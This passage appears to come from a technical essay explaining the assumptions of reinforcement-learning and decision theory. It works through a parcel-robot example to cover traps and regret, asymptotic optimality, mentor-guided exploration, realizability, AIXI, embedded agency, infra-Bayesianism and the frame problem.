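On average the robot loses 1 − q a day in building A and q a day in building B. These losses add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and the robot's regret in that building grows linearly. Tossing a coin loses 0.5 a day in both buildings, as would staying in the lobby if the robot could earn 0.5 a day there. Once the robot has gone through a door, it knows which building it is in but can no longer use this knowledge. Extra memory or computation wouldn't help, because the argument covers every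 policy. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) makes the same point about learning in general. Over broad classes of environments, worst-case regret is linear because the agent can fall into a trap from which it can't recover.

### Optimality in the long run

If no policy can do well from the start in every environment, a theorist can set a weaker standard by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current position. Let V\*(h) be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can achieve after history h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V^π(h) be the expected discounted reward of the agent's own policy π on the same scale. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if V\*(h) − V^π(h) tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this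 difference over time tends to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes as long as the fraction of time they occupy tends to zero.

Under both definitions, an agent can fall into a trap and still count as optimal, as the robot in the cellar does. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that an agent in a "hell" it can't escape is optimal because no policy could do better from there.

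Even this standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate, for any discounting that a program can compute. Their proof also uses two environments that look alike. In one, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down". The other environment behaves identically up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 for ever. The policy never makes such a run, so it never reaches that reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible. Similarly, a parcel robot that gave up on the door for good after a year would never find out that somebody had since removed it.

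Whether an agent can achieve the weak version depends on how far ahead it looks. With geometric discounting, where each reward counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal policy, though no computer could carry it out exactly. The policy usually acts on the first hypothesis that fits everything observed so far. At step i, with probability 1/i, it starts exploring at random for about log i steps. If the agent instead looks further ahead as it gets older, with rewards weighted by 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k, no weakly optimal policy exists.

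A policy that makes random choices can achieve strong asymptotic optimality. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows this with an agent called Inq, which succeeds in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages. A random policy can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring tends to zero, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects its beliefs to change as a result. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the total amount it can learn is also finite, and its exploration eventually dies down.

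But such thorough exploration is dangerous, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning the agent's value doesn't approach the maximum. Under this assumption, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or eventually become inaccessible to it. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

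The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has driven towards the stairs 50 times and then stops doing so. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but gives the maximum reward for ever after a 51st attempt. The agent is supposed to do well in that environment too, so it has to make the 51st attempt and, by the same reasoning, every later one. If each attempt carries a risk of destruction of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000.

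One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out on a great deal.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because "incapacitated" means only that the agent no longer has a recurring opportunity to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in this position would have lost much of its ability to act, which is plausible for an autopilot. But a parcel robot that has moved permanently to a building without stairs or other hazards also counts as incapacitated, though nothing bad has happened to it. The theorem also gives no bound on how soon the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. Most of the danger comes from requiring the agent to do well in *every* computable environment, including absurd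 ones in which the 51st fall down the stairs leads to endless reward. An agent that can rule these out in advance doesn't have to test them, which is one reason to give it domain knowledge.

### Assuming that the agent can recover

The simplest solution is to assume that the robot can return to the lobby. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* defines a recoverability assumption of this kind. It compares an agent that has followed the best policy from the beginning with one that followed the worst policy until step t and then switched to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their future value tends to zero as t grows. This is easier to satisfy if the agent looks further ahead over time, since a ten-minute detour takes up a sixth of the next hour but only a tiny part of the next year.

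Under this assumption, together with conditions on the discounting, asymptotic optimality leads to sublinear regret. Leike shows that Thompson sampling achieves this. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. At first, the parcel robot with the two hypotheses about the door would pick "open on 90% of days" a quarter of the time, so it would soon try the door.

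Assuming that mistakes are recoverable excludes the cases in which exploration is most dangerous. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the common assumption that measurement noise is normally distributed. An algorithm built for normal noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that relies on recoverable mistakes may fail catastrophically when a mistake is permanent. I think this comparison is fair for an agent released into an uncontrolled environment.

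A designer can sometimes make the assumption true, for instance by letting the robot learn on a floor where gates block the stairs. Parents do something similar when they arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not cause permanent harm. The robot still has to leave that floor eventually, and it will have learned little there about stairs.

Another approach restricts the agent to actions that it can probably undo. To identify those actions, the agent must already know something about how the environment behaves.

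### Asking a mentor

A mentor can give the robot information that distinguishes the two buildings before it makes an irreversible choice. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. When Mentee expects to learn a lot, it is likely to hand control to a mentor and watch what happens. Otherwise it does whatever its current beliefs recommend. They prove that the probability of handing over control tends to zero, and that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

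Mentee was tested in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Other cells dispensed rewards. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, Thompson sampling and a third exploring agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than the mentor, while handing control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test illustrates the idea, but it was small and the mentor never made a fatal mistake, so it doesn't show how Mentee would do with a fallible human.

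Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy. If the porter who acts as mentor always takes the way round, the parcel robot may never discover that the door is usually open, and its guarantee is 10 minutes a day. Mentee is also not guaranteed to be safe, because it can still enter a trap while acting on mistaken beliefs.

Stronger guarantees are possible in simpler environments. Cohen and colleagues describe a result by Kosoy for finite environments in which the agent always sees the state. If the mentor has some chance of choosing the best action in every state, and the agent takes an action only in states where it has seen the mentor take it, the agent's total regret stays finite however long it runs. The guarantee doesn't extend to environments where the agent never meets the same state twice.

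### Settling for the best bet

The agent can also accept that it won't do well in both buildings and choose according to how likely it thinks each one is. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, a probability for each possible environment, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. If the robot gives building A a probability of 0.9, it goes left. It then loses nothing in building A and everything in building B, so it expects to lose 0.1 a day.

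Such an agent explores only while it expects exploring to increase its total reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the date will never come, and each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. At the start, the agent should explore, because trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, less than the guaranteed 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the date was in fact step 200, the agent gets only half the available reward from then on.

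The Bayes-optimal agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but it doesn't have to keep trying harmful actions, and it can earn much more reward in the short run than an agent that explores more. Leike gives an example that amounts to choosing between a corridor known to be nearly the best and many untried ones, of which one is slightly better and the rest give no reward. With 100 untried corridors, 100 trips, and rewards of 0.99 for the known corridor and 1 for the best, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known corridor and loses 1 in total compared with always taking the best. Thompson sampling tries about 50 corridors before it finds the best one and loses about 50.

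The Bayes-optimal agent gives up any guarantee that doesn't depend on its prior. Leike shows that an unlucky prior can make such an agent misbehave drastically. For instance, the prior can convince the agent that any departure from its current behaviour will be punished, so it never finds out otherwise. If the prior gives the true environment zero probability, even an agent that explores extensively may never learn how its environment behaves.

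## Having the truth among one's hypotheses

Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal agent both start with a list of hypotheses about how the environment behaves, without knowing which is true. Their guarantees hold only if the true hypothesis is on the list. This condition is a weaker form of complete knowledge, and many models that seem to have dropped the assumption of complete knowledge still rely on it.

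### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage made such a list the starting point of his theory of decisions under uncertainty. In his terms, the "world" is whatever a person is uncertain about, and a state is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates this with a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. These three acts and the two states, in which the egg is good or rotten, give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to five ruined eggs.

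The cook may also not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. Savage therefore lists four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the effect of a rotten egg. This turns ignorance of the dynamics into ignorance of the state. He similarly treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy made at the start.

Savage called this principle "Look before you leap" and thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply it to a whole life, because no human could do it. He thought even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way was too hard. Even a parcel robot that makes ten deliveries, chooses between two routes each day and learns every evening whether the door was open has 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, policies to compare.

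He therefore confined the theory to "small worlds", each derived from a larger world by ignoring some distinctions between states. If the cook cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the small world, but it covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen. The parcel robot's model does the same when it records whether the door is open but not who opened it. Savage distinguished this from leaving out some states, which he thought might be useful if the person considers them virtually impossible. The difference matters to a learner because a coarse description can still be true, whereas no amount of observation will lead a Bayesian learner to a possibility that isn't on its list. Savage couldn't formulate criteria for choosing a small world and believed the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

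Many economists have since applied the theory without this restriction. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objects that Savage's axioms require a person's decisions to be consistent with each other but don't require her beliefs to be accurate. To become consistent, she has to imagine all the news she might ever receive, work out what she would then believe, and revise her initial hunches until they are consistent with those beliefs. She can't finish doing this in a large world. Isaac Newton, for example, couldn't have been expected to consider whether a photon might be in two places at once. Binmore argues that when something unforeseen happens, a sensible person thinks again, and her new beliefs needn't be the ones that Bayes's rule would have given her. He accepts Bayesian methods in game theory, since a game is a small world almost by definition, and in statistics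 when similar priors have worked well before.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) applies the same distinction to learning. In a small world, the learner knows the full structure of its situation, while in a large one it can't anticipate everything that might be relevant. One response is to let the learner add new concepts as it goes along, and another is to start with a list of concepts so long that nothing is missing.

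### A list of every computable environment

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes the second approach. Each of its hypotheses is a computer program q that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The prior weight of a program is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program that is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. At step k of a run that ends at step m, AIXI chooses the action

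aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum covers all programs that would respond to the actions a₁ … aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ, and gives the weight of that sequence of events. The alternating maxima and sums find the best policy, because each later action can depend on earlier observations.

AIXI is not given the state or the dynamics at the start. Its hypotheses are programs, which can differ in whether a door starts open and in whether pushing the door opens it. But the usual guarantees for AIXI assume realizability, meaning that the true environment has positive probability in the prior. AIXI must also work out what every program would output, which no computer can do.

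*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, but he can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows exactly how each one would respond to any sequence of button presses.

### The cost of not knowing which hypothesis is best

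Bayesian reasoning provides one guarantee about log loss, a measure of how badly an agent predicts, that holds even if the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. If the agent gave probability p to what then happened, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. An agent that gives each side of a fair coin probability 1/2 loses 1 bit per toss, and an agent that gave an event a 1 in 8 chance loses 3 bits when it happens. The losses over a sequence of observations e add up to log₂(1/P(e)), where P(e) is the probability the agent gave to the entire sequence beforehand.

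Suppose the agent has a prior π(h) for each hypothesis h, and h gives the sequence a probability h(e). The agent's own probability is the weighted sum

P(e) = Σₕ π(h) h(e).

None of the terms is negative, so P(e) is at least as large as any one of them:

P(e) ≥ π(h) h(e).

Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

log₂(1/P(e)) ≤ log₂(1/h(e)) + log₂(1/π(h)).

The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis h by at most log₂(1/π(h)) bits, where π(h) is the prior probability of h. If that prior is 1/1,024, the agent loses at most 10 bits more than h, however long the sequence. Over 1,000 days, the excess averages at most 0.01 bits a day.

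The derivation makes no assumption about where the observations come from. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. Whenever an expert predicts better than the agent, the agent's trust in that expert grows, so the agent can't fall far behind. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant resist the common description of AIXI as assuming that the world is computable. Even in an uncomputable world, AIXI would predict almost as well as any computable predictor, though even the best of these may be poor.

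### A belief that never settles

Suppose the parcel robot considers only two hypotheses, that the door is open on 90% of days and that it is open on 10% of days, and initially gives each a probability of 1/2. In fact, the door has a probability of 1/2 of being open each day, independently of other days. A porter tells the robot every evening whether the door was open that day.

Each open day multiplies the odds in favour of "90%" by 9, and each shut day divides them by 9. The odds therefore depend only on how many more open days than shut days there have been:

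odds = 9^(open days − shut days).

When open days lead by three, the robot considers "90%" 729 times as likely as "10%". But the lead is a random walk, which goes up or down by 1 each day with equal probability. With probability 1, it returns to zero infinitely often and eventually gets as far as you like in both directions. So the robot will become almost certain of "90%", then almost certain of "10%", and so on for ever. More data doesn't make it more cautious. After 10,000 days, one kind of day is typically ahead by about 80, which gives odds of more than 10⁷⁶ to 1 for one of two false hypotheses.

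Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without realizability, and most of it happens to the robot. Its posterior oscillates, and its probabilities aren't calibrated. On most days it gives an open door a probability near 90% or near 10%, and neither matches how often the door is open. Its estimate of the average is usually wrong by about 40 percentage points. If the door's position depends on which of two caretakers is on duty, one who usually leaves it open and one who usually shuts it, the robot will be almost certain that one of them works every day, when they actually share the job. Estimates of such hidden variables can be wrong even when predictions of the observations are fairly good. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent may also misidentify what causes what.

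The log-loss guarantee still holds, so the robot's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better hypothesis. But each hypothesis loses about 1.74 bits a day on average, while a robot that always predicted 50% would lose only 1 bit a day.

Adding the true hypothesis to the list solves the problem, even if its prior is small. If "open on half the days" has a prior of 1/1,024, it typically becomes more probable than the other two hypotheses within about three weeks, and its probability then approaches 1.

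The robot's choice of route is affected less than its beliefs. Always trying the door would take 9 minutes on average. The robot tries it only when it expects it to be open, which is about half the time in the long run, and otherwise goes round in 10 minutes, so it averages about 9.5. It does worse if it can learn whether the door is open only by trying it. The first time that shut days outnumber open ones, it estimates an 18% chance of an open door and goes round. If it is as short-sighted as the pessimistic robot, it never tries the door again and takes a minute longer per day, on average, than if it always tried.

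A guarantee about an agent's predictions doesn't guarantee good actions, because the log-loss bound covers only what the agent observes, and to choose well it also has to predict what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among its hypotheses. AIXI does maximise expected reward if the environment is drawn from its prior, but that is true almost by definition. Leike's result that Thompson sampling is optimal in the long run also assumes realizability.

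### The agent as part of the world

A designer could try to restore realizability with a longer list. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this can't work for an embedded agent, which is a physical part of the environment it reasons about. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent is part of the world.
2. An exact model of the world includes an exact model of each of its parts, and so of the agent.
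3. An exact model of the agent is as big as the agent.
4. The world contains other things, which also need room in the model.

So no agent can hold an exact model of its world. A parcel robot with a gigabyte of memory would need the whole gigabyte to record the contents of its own memory, leaving none to model the door. A Bayesian agent needs even more memory, because it has to hold the true model along with all the false ones.

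Premise 3 is the weakest, because a short description can specify something very large. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule fits in a few sentences, yet some starting patterns can carry out any computation. A program can even contain a complete description of itself, as programs that print their own code do. If a model is only a description, and the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe are simple enough, a robot could store both in less space than the robot itself takes up.

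Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world might still have the right model in this sense, but they reply that it could then work out the consequences only approximately. To predict tomorrow's door from the laws of physics, the robot would have to simulate the building, including the computer running the simulation. The computer can't finish the simulation before the events it predicts, because it would have to simulate its own work too. I think the argument still holds with this reply, but its conclusion is narrower. An embedded agent can have a true description of its world, but it can't in general use that description to predict everything in detail before it happens.

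### Knowing what one's beliefs imply

Standard Bayesian theory assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, so it can always calculate what its hypotheses predict. Each hypothesis has to assign a probability to every observation, and the agent uses these probabilities to decide how far to change its beliefs. An agent that can't calculate what a hypothesis predicts doesn't know whether an observation counts for or against that hypothesis.

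Savage came across this problem when he listed the decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about. He called the example "a little anomalous", because the person could find any digit by thinking hard enough. A model that assumes logical omniscience assigns probability 1 to the correct value of the millionth digit, but a person who hasn't calculated it can reasonably assign 1/10 to each of the ten possible values.

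Full knowledge of the consequences would cause another problem for an embedded agent, because one of those consequences is its own next action. Suppose the parcel robot can prove that it will take the way round. The usual formula for the probability of an early arrival given that it tries the door is

P(early | try) = P(early and try) / P(try) = 0/0,

so the robot can't compare the two routes.

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can fail in a stranger way. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of how much each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking $5 earns more than taking $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing".

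If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent didn't take the $10. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, then it can prove S. With enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and thinking longer wouldn't help.

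### Beliefs that fast bettors can't exploit

Logical omniscience is hard to give up. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a consistent mathematical theory that includes enough arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, and no computable extension of it settles them all. Demski and Garrabrant explain that for the same reason no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything such a theory implies. An agent that runs on a real computer must therefore have mathematical beliefs that conflict somewhere. If it starts with such beliefs and updates them by Bayes's rule each time it proves something, they swing back and forth instead of approaching sensible estimates. As in the example of the door, this happens because none of the agent's hypotheses is right.

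The traditional argument for consistent probabilities is that they protect against Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. But an agent that hasn't worked out what its beliefs imply can always lose to someone who has. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market for statements. It requires only that no trader using a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If no fast algorithm can predict the digits of π, for example, the price of "this digit is a 7" should approach 1/10 for digits that the agent hasn't had time to calculate.

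An agent that uses logical induction gives up consistency at any particular moment. A trader who has done more computation can still profit by trading against the agent, and the guarantee applies only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. The known algorithm is far too slow to run on a real robot. Demski and Garrabrant call logical induction an early attempt to extend Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies AIXI's prior, to uncertainty about mathematics.

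### Reasoning with sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, addresses the problem that the true environment may not be among an agent's hypotheses. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a mathematical framework for dealing with this problem, called non-realizability, in reinforcement learning. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* says that it builds on imprecise probability, an older theory that uses sets of probability distributions instead of the single distribution Bayesians use.

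In this framework, a hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the environment may follow any of them, switch between them from day to day, or respond to what the agent does. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected result within the set is best. For the parcel robot, one such hypothesis might be "each day the door is open with a probability of at least 0.45". This is true if the door is open on half the days, and also if a spiteful caretaker keeps it shut as often as the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, trying the door takes at most 14 − 4.5 = 9.5 minutes on average, so the robot tries it without needing to know more about how the caretaker behaves.

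The agent can also have a prior over several of these sets and learn which one fits, so it assumes the worst only about the details that a hypothesis leaves open.

Some realizability remains, because at least one set has to contain the truth. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* calls this assumption "much weaker and more realistic" than the usual one. The paper derives limits on regret for a broad class of problems in which nature can choose from the set in response to everything that has happened so far.

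Weaker assumptions give a weaker guarantee. If the robot's only hypothesis is that the door is open with a probability of at least 0.3, trying the door could take 11 minutes on average, so the robot goes round in 10. If the door is in fact open every day, it could have taken 4. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, measures regret against the best result the agent could guarantee if an adversary chose from the set of distributions the hypothesis allows. By that standard, the robot that goes round every day has no regret, even if the door is always open and it loses 6 minutes a day.

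Updating a set of distributions also requires more care than updating one. *Embedded World-Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web version of Demski and Garrabrant's argument, explains that Bayesian updating stops an agent's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday. An agent that updates each distribution in a set separately can lose this consistency. It may abandon a plan it had good reason to make, because the distribution that is worst for the plan as a whole needn't be the worst after a particular observation. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by also tracking what the agent would have received if it had observed something else.

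How much this achieves is still disputed. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines the theory in detail and finds the general guarantees that its supporters can prove so far "pretty weak", but considers it plausible that the theory brings a solution closer. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a newer introduction, defends the choice of problem by arguing that the real world is too complex to compute.

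### AIXI in a world that contains AIXI

AIXI can consider any computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, an environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. One solution is to give the agent and its environment access to the same "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about such agents and answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

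Researchers have often assumed that simpler ways of embedding AIXI fail, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) noted in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that nobody had proved it. They studied "joint AIXI", which treats its own actions as part of the world. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given and predict only the observations and rewards. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also predict the actions, so they gain weight when they predict the agent's own behaviour correctly.

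The negative result for joint AIXI concerns perhaps the simplest environment there is. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same number as the reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns this reliably. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards tends to zero, whereas the probability ordinary AIXI gives always stays above some fixed positive number. These action sequences are uncomputable, and hypotheses that fit them well can gain weight even if they predict the rewards badly.

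Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the agent rescales them to add up to 1, the probability of the correct observation and reward tends to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The failure therefore came from the probability that the agent gave to the sequence ending. For example, if it gives 0.6 to the correct symbol, 0.01 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.39 to the sequence ending, rescaling raises the probability of the correct symbol to about 0.98.

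Neither result shows how well joint AIXI would act. The negative result requires an adversary to choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. The positive result covers only predictions, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with random outcomes. They consider the version of AIXI with reflective oracles an excellent approach to embeddedness, but it still assumes unlimited computation. Self-AIXI, another version, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It also needs a realizability assumption, that an optimal policy is among those it considers.

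### Agents simulated inside their environment

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent that has limited memory. The agent's environment is an unbounded computation, such as the Game of Life, that can simulate any program and applies the same local rule everywhere. The agent is a finite region of this computation, so the rule that runs the world also runs the agent. Some of its cells act as sensors, some store its memory, and some pass on its actions.

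They prove that such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary one facing a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states, provided that the rest of the world affects its memory only through its sensors. The usual boundary between agent and environment can therefore exist even when both are made of the same material. They also prove that, because the agent's memory is finite, there are always patterns of behaviour it can't produce. Designers of learning experiments often impose such a limit by hand, but here it follows from the agent being part of the world, and a larger agent has one too.

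Lewandowski and colleagues then propose that the agent should maximise "interactivity". Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest one that produces x when given y. Interactivity is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where "behaviour" includes both observations and actions. A robot that takes the same route every day scores low because its future is simple. A robot that tosses a coin at every corner also scores low, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but becomes predictable to someone who knows the past.

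No agent can calculate this exactly from the inside, so the paper replaces it with a comparison of prediction errors. The agent's score is the error it would make if it stopped learning now, minus the error it makes if it keeps learning. The paper proves that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity, and that if it ever stops learning, it does worse than it could.

The second result follows largely from the choice of goal. An agent that has stopped learning makes the same errors in both cases, so it scores zero by definition. The parcel robot has a different goal. If its building never changes and it has found the fastest policy, it loses nothing when it stops learning. The stronger claim that any agent in a big enough world should keep learning, whatever its goal, needs a further argument about how often the agent encounters something new.

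In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions and had to keep finding sequences of them that it could learn to predict but couldn't predict yet. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear activation function soon failed and produced actions without any predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which can represent only linear functions, continued to succeed by producing slowly changing waves. Making them wider helped a little, but making them deeper helped much more. The task is a useful test of whether a learning method can keep adapting, but it doesn't test whether an agent can correct false beliefs about an outside world, because it didn't include one.

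## Being the only cause of change

Most environments contain people and machines that change things without waiting for the agent. The single-actor assumption leaves them out, which makes the result of a long plan much easier to predict, because the agent has to keep track of only its own actions. If the parcel robot saw an open door last week and hasn't touched it since, the door is still open. The robot can also think for an hour before it sets out, and nothing will have changed in the meantime.

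### Stating what stays the same

Even with a single actor, a description of change needs more than a list of effects. This is easiest to see in the situation calculus, a logic for worlds in which every change results from a named action. In *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) define a situation as a history, where S₀ is the start and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Facts that can change refer to a situation, so Open(S₀) means the door is open at the start.

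Suppose the door is open and the robot walks down the corridor. A complete account of how walking changes the robot's position doesn't imply Open(do(walk, S₀)), because it doesn't rule out that walking also shuts doors. The modeller has to add that an open door stays open when the robot walks, and that a shut door stays shut. Almost every pair of an action and a fact needs two such statements, called frame axioms, so a model with 100 actions and 50 facts needs about 2 × 100 × 50 = 10,000 of them. Brachman and Levesque give the example of an object's colour, which stays the same when somebody opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new prime minister of Canada. The frame problem is how to avoid writing down and reasoning with all these statements.

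In STRIPS, whatever an action's lists don't mention stays the same. That is an instruction to a program, and a logician needs a statement that can serve in a proof. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, found a way to derive one from the effects alone. For each fact F, let P(a, s) be the condition under which action a makes F true in situation s, and let N(a, s) be the condition under which it makes F false. Now assume that these two conditions are complete. If F was false and became true, P must have held, and if F was true and became false, N must have held. Together these statements are equivalent to a single one, the successor-state axiom:

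F(do(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s)).

In words, F is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was true already and the action doesn't make it false. For the door this becomes

Open(do(a, s)) ↔ a = open ∨ (Open(s) ∧ a ≠ shut).

Walking doesn't appear in the axiom, so it leaves the door as it was. So does any action the modeller adds later without mentioning the door. Fifty facts need 50 of these axioms, and 100 actions need 100 more that give the conditions for performing them, so 150 statements replace 10,000. The theory also has to state that every two actions, such as "walk" and "shut", are different. With 100 actions there are 4,950 such pairs, but a program can check them by comparing names.

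Reiter calls this a simple solution "(sometimes)" in his subtitle. It works only for actions with deterministic effects, and the axioms stay short only if few actions affect each fact, because a fact's axiom must mention every action that can change it. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the representational frame problem of writing down what doesn't change from the inferential one of carrying unchanged facts forward. Successor-state axioms solve the first but do less for the second. A program that applies the axioms one at a time to find which of 50 facts hold after ten actions needs 500 steps, even if only a few facts have changed.

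### Giving outside events a name

The saving depends on the assumption that P and N are complete, which in a single-actor model means that only the actor's own actions change anything. If the door was open and is now shut, the axiom implies that somebody performed the action "shut". If a colleague shuts the door and the model doesn't include that event, a robot that remembers all its own actions will conclude that the door is still open. If it then sees the shut door, its beliefs contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

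Brachman and Levesque list the absence of hidden outside actions and unnamed events among the limitations of the situation calculus. But the notation does allow outside events that have names. In one of their examples, an object breaks if a robot drops it and it is fragile, or if a bomb explodes next to it. The bomb doesn't need a robot to set it off. A modeller can treat the colleague in the same way:

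Open(do(a, s)) ↔ a = open ∨ (Open(s) ∧ a ≠ shut ∧ a ≠ colleague_shuts).

This term is easy to add, but it makes planning harder. The axiom gives the result if the colleague shuts the door, and this version of the situation calculus has no way to state that he has done so or will. Unless the planner has information about how he behaves, it has to allow at every step for the possibility that he acts, which requires nondeterministic planning and a lot of computation.

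### Other people as part of nature

A modeller can leave other actors out, treat them as part of nature, or describe them as agents with their own aims. According to the section *Number of Agents* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, it is reasonable to treat them as nature if the agent's action won't change what they do. This condition is stricter than necessary. It is enough that they follow a fixed rule based on the current state. A colleague who opens the door whenever he sees the robot in front of it does react to the robot, but the robot's position is part of the state, so the robot can treat him like an automatic door.

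The mathematics is short. A stochastic game, as Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) define it in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is like a Markov decision process except that the next state depends on the actions of several agents. Let a be the robot's action and b the combined actions of everyone else, and suppose that the others choose b with a fixed probability q(b | s) in state s. Averaging over their actions gives

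p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) · p(s′ | s, a, b).

The rewards average in the same way. The result is an ordinary single-agent model, so all the methods and guarantees for such models apply. With two colleagues, q has to cover pairs of actions, because people who go to lunch together don't leave their doors open independently.

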